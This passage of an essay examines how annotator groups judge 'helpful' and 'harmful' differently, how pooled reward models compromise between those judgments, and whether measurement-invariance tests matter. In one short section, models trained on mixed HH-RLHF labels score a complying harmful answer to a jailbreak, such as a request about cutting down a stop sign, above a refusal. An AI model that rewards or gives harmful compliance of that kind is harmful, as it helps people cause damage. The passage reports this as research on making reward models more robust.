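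The study closest to the regression test is *What's In My Human Feedback?*, by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026). They learned the qualities from the data rather than choosing them in advance. For each of seven preference datasets, they trained a small neural network to describe the difference between two responses using 32 features, with only about four active for any given pair. A language model then described each feature in words, based on examples. They estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant. Across the datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing.

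The features seem to reflect what annotators had in mind. Some annotators for Community Alignment explained their choices, and in 60.4% of 5,000 cases the explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for inactive features. But the features can't show whether groups weigh correctness differently, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, and the features probably couldn't detect correctness anyway.

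Community Alignment has a median of 67 comparisons per annotator, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each weight varies from person to person:

| Feature of the response | Average weight | Standard deviation across annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Concrete, practical suggestions instead of ethical or philosophical critique | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 |
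| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 |

Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, although most prefer lists. If weights follow a normal distribution, only about 4% of annotators would have a negative weight on practical suggestions. Annotators thus largely agree on the value of practical suggestions, which seem most central to being helpful, and disagree most about format, which looks like a matter of taste. This pattern is unlikely to be just noise, because estimates of how much each weight varied across annotators had a correlation of 0.77 between two random halves of the annotators.

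The evidence on groups is weaker. Movva and colleagues tested whether each weight differed by age, country, education, gender or politics, and found 17 significant differences in roughly 155 tests. For example, the weight on paragraphs differed by age, education and gender, and the weight on cultural or spiritual reflections differed by politics and education. They report p-values for these differences but not their size or direction.

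The p-values are probably too small. The test compares two regressions that have no term for the individual annotator, so it appears to treat all of a person's choices as independent. With 67 choices per person and the individual variation seen for paragraphs, the true standard error would be about twice the one used in the test. If the gender test compared two groups, its p-value for paragraphs would rise from 0.000005 to about 0.02, which isn't significant after correcting for the number of features. The difference by politics in the weight on cultural or spiritual reflections would remain significant by a wide margin, because its p-value is far smaller and individuals vary less on that feature.

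Because the tests compare raw weights, some of the results could also reflect differences in how consistently the groups choose. Such differences affect the largest weights most, such as those for paragraphs and practical suggestions. Several of the differences by education and gender fit this pattern, but the political differences don't, because they involve neither paragraphs nor practical suggestions.

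Political groups therefore probably weigh cultural or spiritual reflections differently. This is the best evidence so far that groups value different qualities, and it resembles Ghafouri and colleagues' worry that some annotators take "helpful" to mean informative and others supportive. But the annotators were choosing what they preferred, so they may well differ only in taste.

Feature descriptions can also be misleading. Sustainability lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The example responses brought up sustainability when nobody had asked about it. A beginner who wanted to build a website got advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy. The weight on sustainability also differed by politics and country, but these groups may differ in how much they mind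 irrelevant advice rather than in how much they care about the environment.

Movva and colleagues removed the two-thirds of comparisons in Community Alignment that aren't in English, so their country results also can't show whether French or Brazilian annotators judge responses differently in their own languages.

Group differences also need to be checked on new annotators. *Who and What?* looked for similar effects in D3CODE, a dataset about offensive language. About 40% of the effects that held up were interactions between wording and annotator characteristics. But one of these interactions, between abusive words and being Egyptian, appeared in only one half of the annotators.

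### Asking different questions

Groups can appear to have different priorities because they ask about different things. Suppose two groups would judge any given response identically, with both giving correctness a weight of 8 and warmth a weight of 2 for answers about tax, and the reverse for answers about grief. If 80% of group A's prompts are about tax and 80% of group B's are about grief, a regression that ignores the topic will give group A weights of about 6.8 for correctness and 3.2 for warmth, and group B the opposite.

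PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts. After accounting for the type of conversation, Kirk and colleagues found that 11% of the tested links between participants' characteristics and their topics were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did.

Topics also differ in how far a correct answer settles which response is better. In *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), three annotators classified 150 pairs of responses from six datasets, including PRISM, and judged that 106 of the prompts allowed more than one correct answer. For these prompts, a reward model's predictions correlated at 0.57 with the annotators' estimates of how 10 people would vote, compared with 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer. The preferences of a group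 that asks more open-ended questions may therefore look harder to predict, even if the group means the same thing by "helpful" as other groups do.

PRISM's model rankings vary by region, but it's hard to know why. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. Differences in topic may explain some of this movement, because the rankings balance the types of conversation but not the topics within them. Chance may also contribute, since random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings of the top ten models. Rankings also don't show which qualities people were rewarding. When Kirk and colleagues regressed scores on features such as length, formatting and refusals, the features explained only 6% of the variation. The regression used one set of weights for everyone, so it can't show whether groups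 valued these features differently.

Before using the chatbots, PRISM participants also rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. The importance of a model reflecting the participant's values averaged 54, and ratings varied much more, with a standard deviation of 26.

High importance ratings don't show which qualities people would give up for others. Someone who rates both factuality and fluency at 90 must still choose between a clumsy answer that is right and an elegant one that is wrong. The stated priorities also correlated only weakly with the ratings people gave the same qualities after their conversations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may be responsible. People may also be poor at predicting what will sway them.

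Those later ratings could support a more direct test because participants rated helpfulness by name. After each of 8,011 conversations, they scored their favorite model on helpfulness and several other qualities. A researcher could regress the helpfulness rating on the others, let the weights differ by region or religion, and control for topic. But participants rated only the model whose opening response they had scored highest. If one group picks its favorites for their warmth, nearly all of them will be warm, leaving little variation from which to estimate how much warmth matters to that group. Many ratings are also bunched near 100, and the models had instructions to keep their responses to 50 words or fewer, so researchers can learn little from the data about how groups weigh detail against brevity.

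## What does a reward model learn when groups judge different things?

A reward model gives each response one score. If some annotators judge information and others judge warmth, that score is a compromise between the two. Which response scores higher depends on how large each group is, how decisively it chooses, and which other responses are in the dataset. The problem is clear in experiments that deliberately mix labels for different criteria, but the evidence on demographic groups is much weaker.

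### Fitting one score to two groups

Suppose 60% of annotators judge how informative a response is and favor A over B by 1 unit of log-odds. The other 40% judge warmth and favor B by 3 units. As in the set-up of *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), a randomly drawn annotator makes each comparison and follows their own Bradley–Terry model. The chance that a record shows A as the winner is

p = 0.6 × σ(1) + 0.4 × σ(−3) = 0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.047 = 0.458

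where σ(x) = exp(x) / [1 + exp(x)] converts log-odds to a probability.

The reward model learns a single gap, d, equal to A's score minus B's. Training maximizes the average log probability, p log σ(d) + (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)). The slope of this expression in d is p − σ(d), which is zero when σ(d) = p. Here p = 0.458, so d = log(0.458/0.542) ≈ −0.17, and B scores higher even though most annotators prefer A.

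The result changes if the warmth group chooses less decisively:

| Warmth group favors B by | Chance of choosing A | Fitted gap (A minus B) | Average of the annotators' own gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.458 | −0.17 | −0.60 |
| 1.6 | 0.506 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0.546 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

A group's gap reflects both how strong its opinions are and how consistently it chooses. If tiredness made the warmth group less consistent and cut its gap from 3 to 1, A would overtake B even though no one had changed their mind about either response.

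The strength of a group's preference also affects the result only up to a limit. If the information group favored A by 3, A would win at least 57% of comparisons, no matter how strongly the warmth group preferred B.

The fitted score measures neither construct. A score for information would put A ahead by 1, and a score for warmth would put B ahead by 3. The average in the last column isn't obviously a better target, since it weights a unit of information and a unit of warmth equally, and nothing in the choices justifies that weighting.

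### Pooled training follows a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled training ranks any number of responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of winning against the others.

The proof rests on a property of the best fit, where each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

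Σ_c σ(s_a − s_c) = Σ_c p(a, c)

Here s_a is the score of response a, and p(a, c) is the pooled chance that an annotator chooses a over c. If we count a comparison of a response with itself as half a win on both sides of the equation, the left side is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

The theorem assumes that the developer compares every pair of responses equally often, has unlimited data, and lets each response take any score. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly, so the theorem is only a guide to what they learn. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the result to Zermelo, whose version assumed that all choices came from one Bradley–Terry model. The paper also defines the Borda count relative to the distribution of responses from which the developer draws the candidates.

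That distribution can decide which response scores higher. For example, in the last row of the table, annotators choose A over B 54.6% of the time. Suppose the developer adds two uninformative but fairly warm responses, C and D. The information group places them 3 units below B, and the warmth group places them halfway between A and B.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
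|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 54.6% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 67.6% |
| B wins | 45.4% | – | 82.1% | 82.1% | 69.8% |

B now gets the higher score, although annotators still prefer A when they compare the two directly. The information group almost always rejects C and D, whether they are paired with A or B, so these comparisons mostly reflect the warmth group's preference for B. If only C had been added, A would still have scored higher.

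Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In this example, members of the information group could help A by choosing C and D over B, even though they prefer B.

If annotators always choose the response they like more, a response's Borda count is its average percentile in their personal rankings. Suppose a correct but cold reply is at the 90th percentile for annotators who judge information and the 20th for those who judge warmth. With the same 60/40 split, it averages 62 and ranks above a reply at the 60th percentile for both groups.

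Percentiles don't reflect how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so answers that mention it get a lower pooled score. The few students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain. The researchers add that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

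Pooled training ranks responses by their average value to annotators if disagreement acts like the same random noise on every response. Groups that judge different constructs break this condition because they disagree mainly about particular kinds of response, such as correct but cold ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if people always pick the response they prefer, no method can always recover the average ranking from their choices alone.

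Some randomness in a person's choices helps, because how often they pick A over B shows how much they prefer A. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that enough repeated comparisons would recover one person's values, up to a constant, but that this isn't obviously true when each choice may come from a different person.

### When the prompt reveals the group

So far, both groups have judged the same prompts. If they judge different prompts, the reward model can learn to apply one group's construct to some topics and the other group's to the rest.

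Suppose each group judges tax and grief prompts the same way, but the information group supplies 90% of the choices on tax prompts and the warmth group supplies 90% on grief prompts. For a pair like the original one, with gaps of 1 and 3, annotators choose A 66% of the time on tax prompts but only 12% on grief prompts. The model seems to have learned that people want information about tax and comfort about grief, but the difference comes from which group supplied most of the choices on each topic. A member of the information group who asks about grief will get the warmer answer, though they would choose the informative one 73% of the time.

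Testing the model on held-out data from the same source won't reveal this, because the warmth group also supplies 90% of the grief prompts there. If the groups supplied equal numbers of choices on each topic, the chance of choosing A would be 39% for both topics. The model would then treat the topics the same way, but it would again learn a compromise between the two constructs.

Language can separate groups even more completely. If a mistranslated instruction leads Hindi-speaking annotators to judge politeness while everyone else judges helpfulness, the reward model will learn to reward politeness in Hindi and will predict new Hindi annotations well. It would learn the same thing if the translation were correct and Hindi speakers valued politeness more.

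*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes the general problem as confounding, because a user's objectives influence both the prompts they write and the responses they choose. Its case study varies the probability that a prompt's type matches the user's objective. With two objectives, a probability of 0.5 makes the prompt's type independent of the objective, which removes the confounding.

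### Reward models trained on mixed criteria

HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, combines labels for two constructs. For half the comparisons, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

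| Training labels | Scores the harmful answer above the safe one | Agrees with helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The researchers explain the 25.1% as a Borda-style compromise, in which a harmful answer earns enough credit for helpfulness to beat a refusal.

The harmlessness labels come largely from harmful requests, so the combined model can often use the prompt to determine which criterion applies. This confounding may also help explain why it loses only about four points on helpfulness. But a jailbreak makes a harmful request look ordinary. When one jailbreak prompt requested a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, the combined model gave a higher score to the answer that complied.

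Shen and colleagues give an even clearer example in their experiments with MiCRo, their mixture of reward models. They trained a single reward model on comparisons from RPR, a dataset that labels pairs of responses by criteria such as humor, clarity and scientific rigor. They pooled the criteria and dropped training pairs on which all of them agreed. The model agreed with 88% of the humor labels but only 47% of the clarity labels and 33% of the scientific rigor labels, which means it usually preferred the less rigorous response.

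Dropping the pairs without conflict makes the effect larger than it would be in ordinary data. Still, the result shows that a pooled score can agree closely with some criteria and conflict with others.

### Training on different groups' judgments

The researchers knew which criterion each label in these datasets came from. Results from studies of demographic groups are harder to interpret because researchers don't know what each group was judging.

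An early study, *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024), examined fairness in content moderation. The researchers showed 1,000 people pairs of similar, often toxic comments about different groups and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one and keep the other. They combined the answers with older data and trained small language models on each demographic group's labels.

The model trained on men's labels predicted women's labels more accurately (62.7%) than the model trained on women's labels did (62.0%). Guessing would score 50%. Similarly, the model trained on people under 38 predicted older annotators' labels with 62.9% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for the model trained on older annotators. If the groups had very different ideas of fairness, the model trained on each group should have predicted that group's labels best.

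This is only weak evidence that the groups agree, because the models weren't very accurate and the groups supplied different amounts of data. Another reason is that most of the older data lacked personal opinions, so the labels recorded what annotators thought the average American would say, and people with different views can make the same guess.

Lerner and colleagues then combined the groups' models in a vote, with equal weight for each model. The vote was significantly more accurate than a single model trained on pooled labels for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and never significantly less accurate. Equal weighting may not be the reason, because a vote among several models is often more accurate than one model, and the gains extended to older white women who were Democrats, a group already well represented in the data. A fairer comparison would be with a vote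 among several models trained on pooled labels.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine existing reward models on PRISM. They measured how often each model preferred the same response as the participant, then took the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. The gap was 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points for gender, 2.7 to 8.1 for location and 7.8 to 16.1 for religion.

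The largest gap among many small religious groups can be wide by chance. One model's gap of 10.1 points had a p-value of 0.22. A reward model can also agree less with one group than another even when both judge the same thing. If two groups usually favor the same responses, but one picks them 80% of the time and the other 75%, a reward model that always picks those responses will show a five-point gap. Differences in what the groups asked about could also widen the gaps.

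The same team tried to repair two of the models. They had language models answer controversial questions as members of different groups, then trained the reward models to score these answers equally while limiting other changes. The average agreement gap fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for the other. They chose the training settings using the test data, so these figures probably overstate the improvement somewhat.

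The second model's results on standard tests of chat, safety and reasoning fell by 5 to 11 points. Lower accuracy can itself shrink the gaps between groups, since a reward model that guessed at random would agree with every group half the time. Li, Fang and colleagues report that agreement rose for groups the models had served poorly, so lower accuracy doesn't fully explain the smaller gaps. But the repair equalises scores without showing why they differed, and it couldn't separate information from warmth if the original labels had mixed them.

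In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues went a step further and trained language models on different groups' feedback. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate five responses each on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings. They then trained seven models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

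| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The gender difference is about a seventh of the total reduction in toxicity from training on everyone's ratings (0.242). The political difference is more than half the total gain in emotional awareness (0.083).

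Differences in strictness explain these results at least as well as differences in meaning. Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did, while conservative and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants did. In each case, the more lenient group's feedback produced the model with the worse score. The training method requires pairs of responses, but participants rated responses one at a time, so leniency could carry over into training, depending on how the researchers turned ratings into pairs.

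The scoring depends on the assumption that every group means the same thing by emotional awareness, which is what an invariance test would check. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it applied one idea of emotional awareness to every model. If Black participants meant something different by the term, a model that had learned their meaning well could still score lower. Ali and colleagues could have checked this by asking people from each group to rate the trained models' answers.

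The study also compared ways to handle disagreement between annotators. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when every rating was kept, by 0.229 when the ratings for each response were averaged, and by 0.158 when the majority label was used. It fell by only 0.039 when training used only responses with full agreement, but that left little data because annotators disagreed on 85% of the responses. Averaging and majority voting both produce one label per response, so the larger reduction from averaging suggests that disagreement contains useful information.

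### Can richer reward models absorb the problem?

Some reward models are designed to represent disagreement. A mixture model learns several scores for each response, a personalised model adapts its scores to the user, and a distributional model gives each response a range of scores. One objection is that if these models work, developers might not need to find out what each group was judging. Ghafouri and colleagues call a version of this objection the strongest form of the standard view, because models with terms for individual annotators and questions already exist.

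MiCRo's second stage learns when to use each score by training on 50 examples per criterion, which come with a description of what the user wants.

| Training data | Test data | Single reward model | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| Large general dataset | RPR | 80.0% | 81.1% |

Most of the 16-point gain on RPR comes from how badly pooled training did on RPR's deliberately conflicting data, since a single reward model trained on the large general dataset reached 80.0% on the same test. The other gains are one to four points. On HelpSteer2, MiCRo improved on helpfulness, correctness and coherence but did worse on complexity and verbosity.

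The descriptions also helped MiCRo by specifying which criterion applied. It can separate criteria that researchers have mixed together, but this doesn't show that it can discover which criteria unlabelled groups of people used.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional model can make a chatbot more cautious. They judged each HH-RLHF response by the bottom 1% of its range of scores. With this rule, the better of their two versions scored the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary model. Agreement with helpfulness labels fell by only two points. The improvement depended on the rule, because without it the same version scored the harmful answer higher in 32.1% of jailbreaks.

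The model also estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the responses themselves rather than from unrecorded factors such as the annotator's criterion. In one version, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together, so the model detected the mixing. But in the other version, the share was 0.53 for harmlessness labels alone, so a low share isn't enough to show that annotators judged different constructs.

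Choices alone often can't even show that there are two groups. In the first example, the groups together chose A 45.8% of the time. A single population in which everyone slightly favored B would produce the same figure. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices from a mixed population don't identify the different types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses. Linking each person's choices across many pairs also helps, because it shows which preferences occur together, but many datasets don't record who made each choice.

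*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) reports a related limit for personalised models trained to infer a new person's preferences from a few examples. On simulated data, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 92.5% for people like those in training to 69.4% for people with unfamiliar preferences. Adding response times raised accuracy for the latter group to 87.5%, because people tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one option.

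They also tested 42 people's choices between foods. With 16 examples per new person, adding response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. They conclude that this kind of adaptation is impossible from choices alone, but their proof covers only a simplified model that decodes choices in a fixed, linear way. Under their own assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover a new person's preferences from enough choices.

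Even with a perfect model of each person's choices, a developer couldn't tell whether those choices reflect values or a misreading of the question. Suppose the developer fits a mixture model and finds that 40% of annotators reward warmth. If those annotators misread "helpful", personalising the chatbot instead of fixing the question will give them warm but less informative answers, which they may never have wanted. Response times wouldn't help, since someone who has misread the question can answer quickly and confidently.

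Noise also needs its own treatment. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a single noise model can't distinguish answers that contain no information about values from answers that depend on how the question was framed. They are right about this, although a mixture model could still identify annotators who choose at random and give them less weight. They also argue that standard noise models work poorly because inconsistent annotators tend to give lower harm ratings. This argument is weaker, since a severity term for each annotator could account for that tendency.

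Why groups disagree matters more when annotators are judging on behalf of other people. A user who keeps choosing warm replies from their own chatbot probably wants warm replies, whatever they think "helpful" means, so a personalised model can follow their choices. Paid annotators who judge harm make decisions that affect others. If some of them take "harmful" to mean offensive, a mixture model will learn a score for offensiveness, and the developer could mistake it for one group's view of danger.

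## How much does a failed invariance test matter?

When an invariance test fails, a comparison between groups may be wrong or almost unaffected. Psychologists and political scientists have argued for years about which is more common, mostly using surveys that compare countries. Several arguments made by critics of invariance testing also apply to preference data. But the critics' most reassuring evidence comes from countries that differ widely, whereas gaps between annotator groups are usually small.

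### The dispute over comparing averages

On the standard view, researchers can't compare groups' averages without scalar invariance, because a higher intercept on even one question raises a group's average. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, 2023) defends this view with two examples in which ignoring non-invariance substantially distorts the conclusions.

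They were replying to *Non-Invariance*, a 2021 paper by the political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues. It argues that a failed test is poor evidence that people understand the questions differently, and that the failure does not affect how a set of questions relates to other variables. *Against the Mainstream* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2023) presents the arithmetic part of the argument, that non-invariance is an artifact of comparing groups with different averages on scales with fixed end points.

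For example, suppose 50% of a group answers yes to one question and 65% to another. The correlation between the two questions can't exceed 0.73. In a group where the figures are 5% and 20%, it can't exceed 0.46. The questions may therefore seem less closely related in the second group even if everyone understands them the same way.

This could easily happen with harm ratings, which often crowd at the bottom of the scale. But Meuleman and colleagues point out that factor models exist for ordered categories. These models estimate the correlation between people's underlying impressions, which doesn't have the same ceiling. So crowded ratings are a good reason to use such a model, but not to skip the test.

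Welzel and colleagues also argue that measures of values are formative, so their parts needn't be correlated. Meuleman and colleagues reply that Welzel's group doesn't give enough theoretical support for this claim. The formative argument is stronger for helpfulness, which does seem to be made up of qualities such as correctness and warmth. But two groups that weigh those qualities differently are still scoring different things, which a researcher can test for by comparing the weights.

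Other critics argue that groups can be compared without invariance. A gap that varies from question to question still has an average, just as a drug that helps some patients more than others has an average effect. In annotation, though, the average depends on which responses are in the dataset. In the earlier invented example, both groups gave a soup recipe the same rating, but group B rated a rude joke 3 points higher than group A did, a wrong drug dose 2 points lower and a cruel prank 1 point lower. The average gap over these four responses is 0. Adding another joke with the same 3-point gap would raise the average to 0.6 points. Neither average predicts how the groups would differ on the responses that a chatbot's users see.

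*Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) reviews the dispute and quotes two further complaints. Robitzsch and Lüdtke warn that the test shouldn't replace the harder, non-statistical work of showing that measurements are equivalent. Funder and Gardiner call the tone of the discussion "unhelpful, unscientific, and discouraging", and fear that it puts researchers who collect data in several countries at a disadvantage to those who stay on their home campus. Annotation could create the same incentive, because a developer can avoid failing a test across countries by hiring annotators in only one.

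### How much does correcting for non-invariance change?

Bratt tested the critics' claims using European Social Survey data on trust, collected from 546,954 people in 39 countries between 2002 and 2024. Three questions measured trust in other people and three measured trust in political institutions. Scalar invariance across countries failed, even by the lenient rules based on fit indices. Bratt then compared each country's plain average with its score from the alignment method, which adjusts for unequal loadings and intercepts.

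Within each of the 11 survey rounds, the countries' plain averages and aligned scores had a correlation of 0.994 to 0.999 for social trust and 0.983 to 0.998 for political trust. The failed test therefore made little difference to which countries seemed more trusting. But the plain averages made the countries look more distinct than they should. For social trust, 3.0% to 5.5% of the countries' confidence intervals overlapped with plain averages, compared with 4.7% to 8.4% with aligned scores.

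Correcting the scores mattered more when Bratt followed single countries over time. Most of the correlations were still above 0.98, but those for political trust were 0.904 in the United Kingdom and 0.786 in Belgium. Bratt doesn't explain the Belgian result. One possible reason is that trust varies less within a country over time than between countries, so biases of the same size matter more.

Suppose unequal intercepts add random biases with a standard deviation of 0.1 points to a set of averages. If the true averages have a standard deviation of 1 point, the biased averages correlate with them at 0.995. If the true averages have a standard deviation of only 0.13 points, the correlation falls to 0.79.

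The differences between annotator groups are probably closer in size to the changes in Belgium over time than to the differences between European countries. On the DIVE images, five ethnic groups rated how harmful the images were to them personally, and their averages ranged only from 0.70 to 1.09 on a 0-to-4 scale. Two of the groups were 0.02 points apart. A bias of a tenth of a point could change the order of some of these groups.

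Agreement between plain and aligned scores also doesn't show that either is right, because alignment can't remove a bias that affects every question equally. For example, during the pandemic, nine of 31 countries in the survey let people fill in the questionnaire themselves instead of talking to an interviewer. Reported trust dropped in those countries and recovered in the next round, while there was no such drop in the countries that kept interviewers. Bratt attributes the drop to people giving less socially desirable answers when no interviewer is present.

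The invariance test did not detect this. It flagged 6.9% of the parameters for social trust in the pandemic round, compared with 7.6% in the round before and 11.4% in the round after. The share for political trust was also lowest in the pandemic round. The test can't distinguish a change that lowers the answers to all three questions together from a real fall in trust. Giving one country's annotators a different interface or a badly translated scale could produce a similar shift, and the groups could still pass the test.

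A pass also doesn't mean that individual ratings are comparable. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, asks whether two people from different groups with the same total score have the same expected level of the construct. Under scalar invariance, the gap between their expected levels (group B minus group A) is

κ(1 − ω_B) + (ω_B − ω_A)C

Here κ is group B's average on the construct minus group A's, and ω is the share of variance in a group's total scores that the construct explains. C is the total score converted to the construct's scale, with group A's average set to zero.

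Suppose one annotator rates each response on several questions, and the two groups see equally harmful batches, so κ is 0. Group A's ratings have an ω of 0.8 and group B's an ω of 0.6. If a response's total matches a harm level two standard deviations above average, the best estimate of its actual harm is 1.6 standard deviations above average when the annotator is from group A and 1.2 when they are from group B, because chance contributes more to extreme scores from the noisier group. A developer who treats equal totals as equal harm will therefore overestimate the harm of the responses group B rates worst, although averaging several annotators' ratings of each response reduces the problem.

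### Statistical significance and practical effects

Large preference datasets make it easy to find differences that don't matter. Suppose one group flags 50% of responses and another flags 51% of the same responses. With 1,000 independent judgments per group, the difference is far from significant. With 100,000 per group, the p-value is below 0.00001, but the difference is still one percentage point. Bratt points out that requiring researchers to pass such tests could encourage them to collect less data.

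Fit indices and the ETS categories help, but they don't show a developer what would change in the labels. Bratt cites a recommendation from earlier work to check how much the differences in parameters affect a study's conclusions. For preference data, this means calculating how many labels or choices those differences would change.

In the earlier example of an unequal intercept, group B's average over three questions was 4 points higher than group A's, although the groups saw equal harm. That difference could matter a lot if the developer labels a response harmful when its average passes a cut-off. With a standard deviation of 20 points across responses and a cut-off at group A's mean, the developer would label 58% of responses harmful using group B's ratings, compared with 50% using group A's. But if the developer only uses the ratings to decide which of two responses is worse, and the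 same annotator rates both, the 4 points cancel.

Counting changed labels in the existing data can still understate the problem. Suppose annotators prefer a warm but wrong answer to a cold but correct one, and only 3% of pairs offer that choice. Correcting those labels would hardly change the reward model's overall accuracy. But a chatbot trained on the uncorrected labels might learn to write warm but wrong answers much more often than they appear in the dataset.

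### Can outside evidence replace the test?

Some critics would judge comparability by how scores relate to other variables. In *Measurement Equivalence*, Welzel proposes that a measure is equivalent across countries if similar scores go with similar levels of other variables of interest. Kusano and colleagues make a related argument in a 2025 paper on the General System Justification scale, which measures how fair people think their society is. According to *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on that paper, they correlate countries' scores with external indices and argue that strict invariance requirements can obscure meaningful differences between countries.

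Meuleman and colleagues object that comparing such correlations already assumes that the scores are comparable. *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias* (2023) supports this with two simulations and research on response styles, habits such as agreeing with every statement. The commentary on Kusano and colleagues reports a simulation based on their data. Unequal intercepts generally weakened the correlations between countries' scores and the outside measure and made them less stable. This bias inflated the correlations when it ran in the same direction as the construct and suppressed them when it ran in the opposite direction.

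The same thing could happen with annotators. Suppose a researcher checks harm ratings by asking the same annotators whether they would report each response to the developer. Annotators who tend to say yes to everything will give high harm ratings and also say they would report many responses. The two measures will be correlated as expected, even if some annotators take "harmful" to mean dangerous and others take it to mean offensive.

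Sočan also cites Roger Millsap's theorem that measurement invariance and equal prediction of an outside variable can both hold only under restrictive conditions. So if harm ratings predict some outcome equally well in two groups, this doesn't show that the groups rate harm in the same way.

Much preference data also has no good outcome to predict. A developer can run code to see whether it works, or ask a pharmacist whether a dose is safe, but could then train on those results and would need the annotators less. There is no such independent check on whether a joke is humiliating, because the evidence is how people react to it, which is what the ratings record. Outside evidence is therefore scarcest for the judgments on which groups seem most likely to differ.

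The commentary also argues that adjusting overall scores for demographics doesn't correct for bias in particular questions. In the example with the joke and the drug dose, subtracting each group's average wouldn't remove the bias, because the averages are already equal. But the commentary agrees with Kusano and colleagues that invariance shouldn't be a requirement for comparing groups. It recommends treating a failure as informative and modelling its causes. This seems the right approach for preference data, since a developer can't fix a question without knowing why the groups answered it differently.

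### Are demographic groups the wrong unit?

Another objection is that age, race and gender explain so little about annotators that testing for invariance between these groups is pointless. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this objection in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,648 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States. They then trained Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict how a particular person would rate a particular text.

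One version of the model was given only the text. The table shows how much other versions improved on it when also given information about the annotator.

| Information added | Known annotators, new texts | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and education | Small improvement | Negligible |
| An ID number for each annotator | Much larger improvement | Negligible |
| Both | About the same as the ID alone | Negligible |

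If demographics are related to how people rate, they should help a model predict the ratings of people it has never seen, which an ID number can't do. Orlikowski and colleagues found out why demographics had seemed to help with known annotators. The improvement came mostly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, so the model could use the combination as an ID. Predictions didn't consistently improve for people with common combinations.

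These results are a strong argument against using demographics to guess how an individual will rate a text, but they don't rule out large differences between groups on particular kinds of text. Suppose two equally large groups flag 95% of texts at the same rate, but 70% of one group and 30% of the other flag each of the remaining texts. Knowing an annotator's group then raises the accuracy of predicting their label on the remaining texts from 50% to 70%. Accuracy over the whole dataset rises by only one percentage point, even though the groups' majority labels are opposite on 5% of the texts.

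Orlikowski and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may have learned little because demographic effects are small on average, and they cite earlier research that found stronger effects when the text concerns the annotator's own group. Some datasets also had few annotators to learn from. The safety ratings come from the 104 DICES annotators, who had to be split between training and testing. But the sentiment data has 1,481 annotators, and demographics hardly helped there either.

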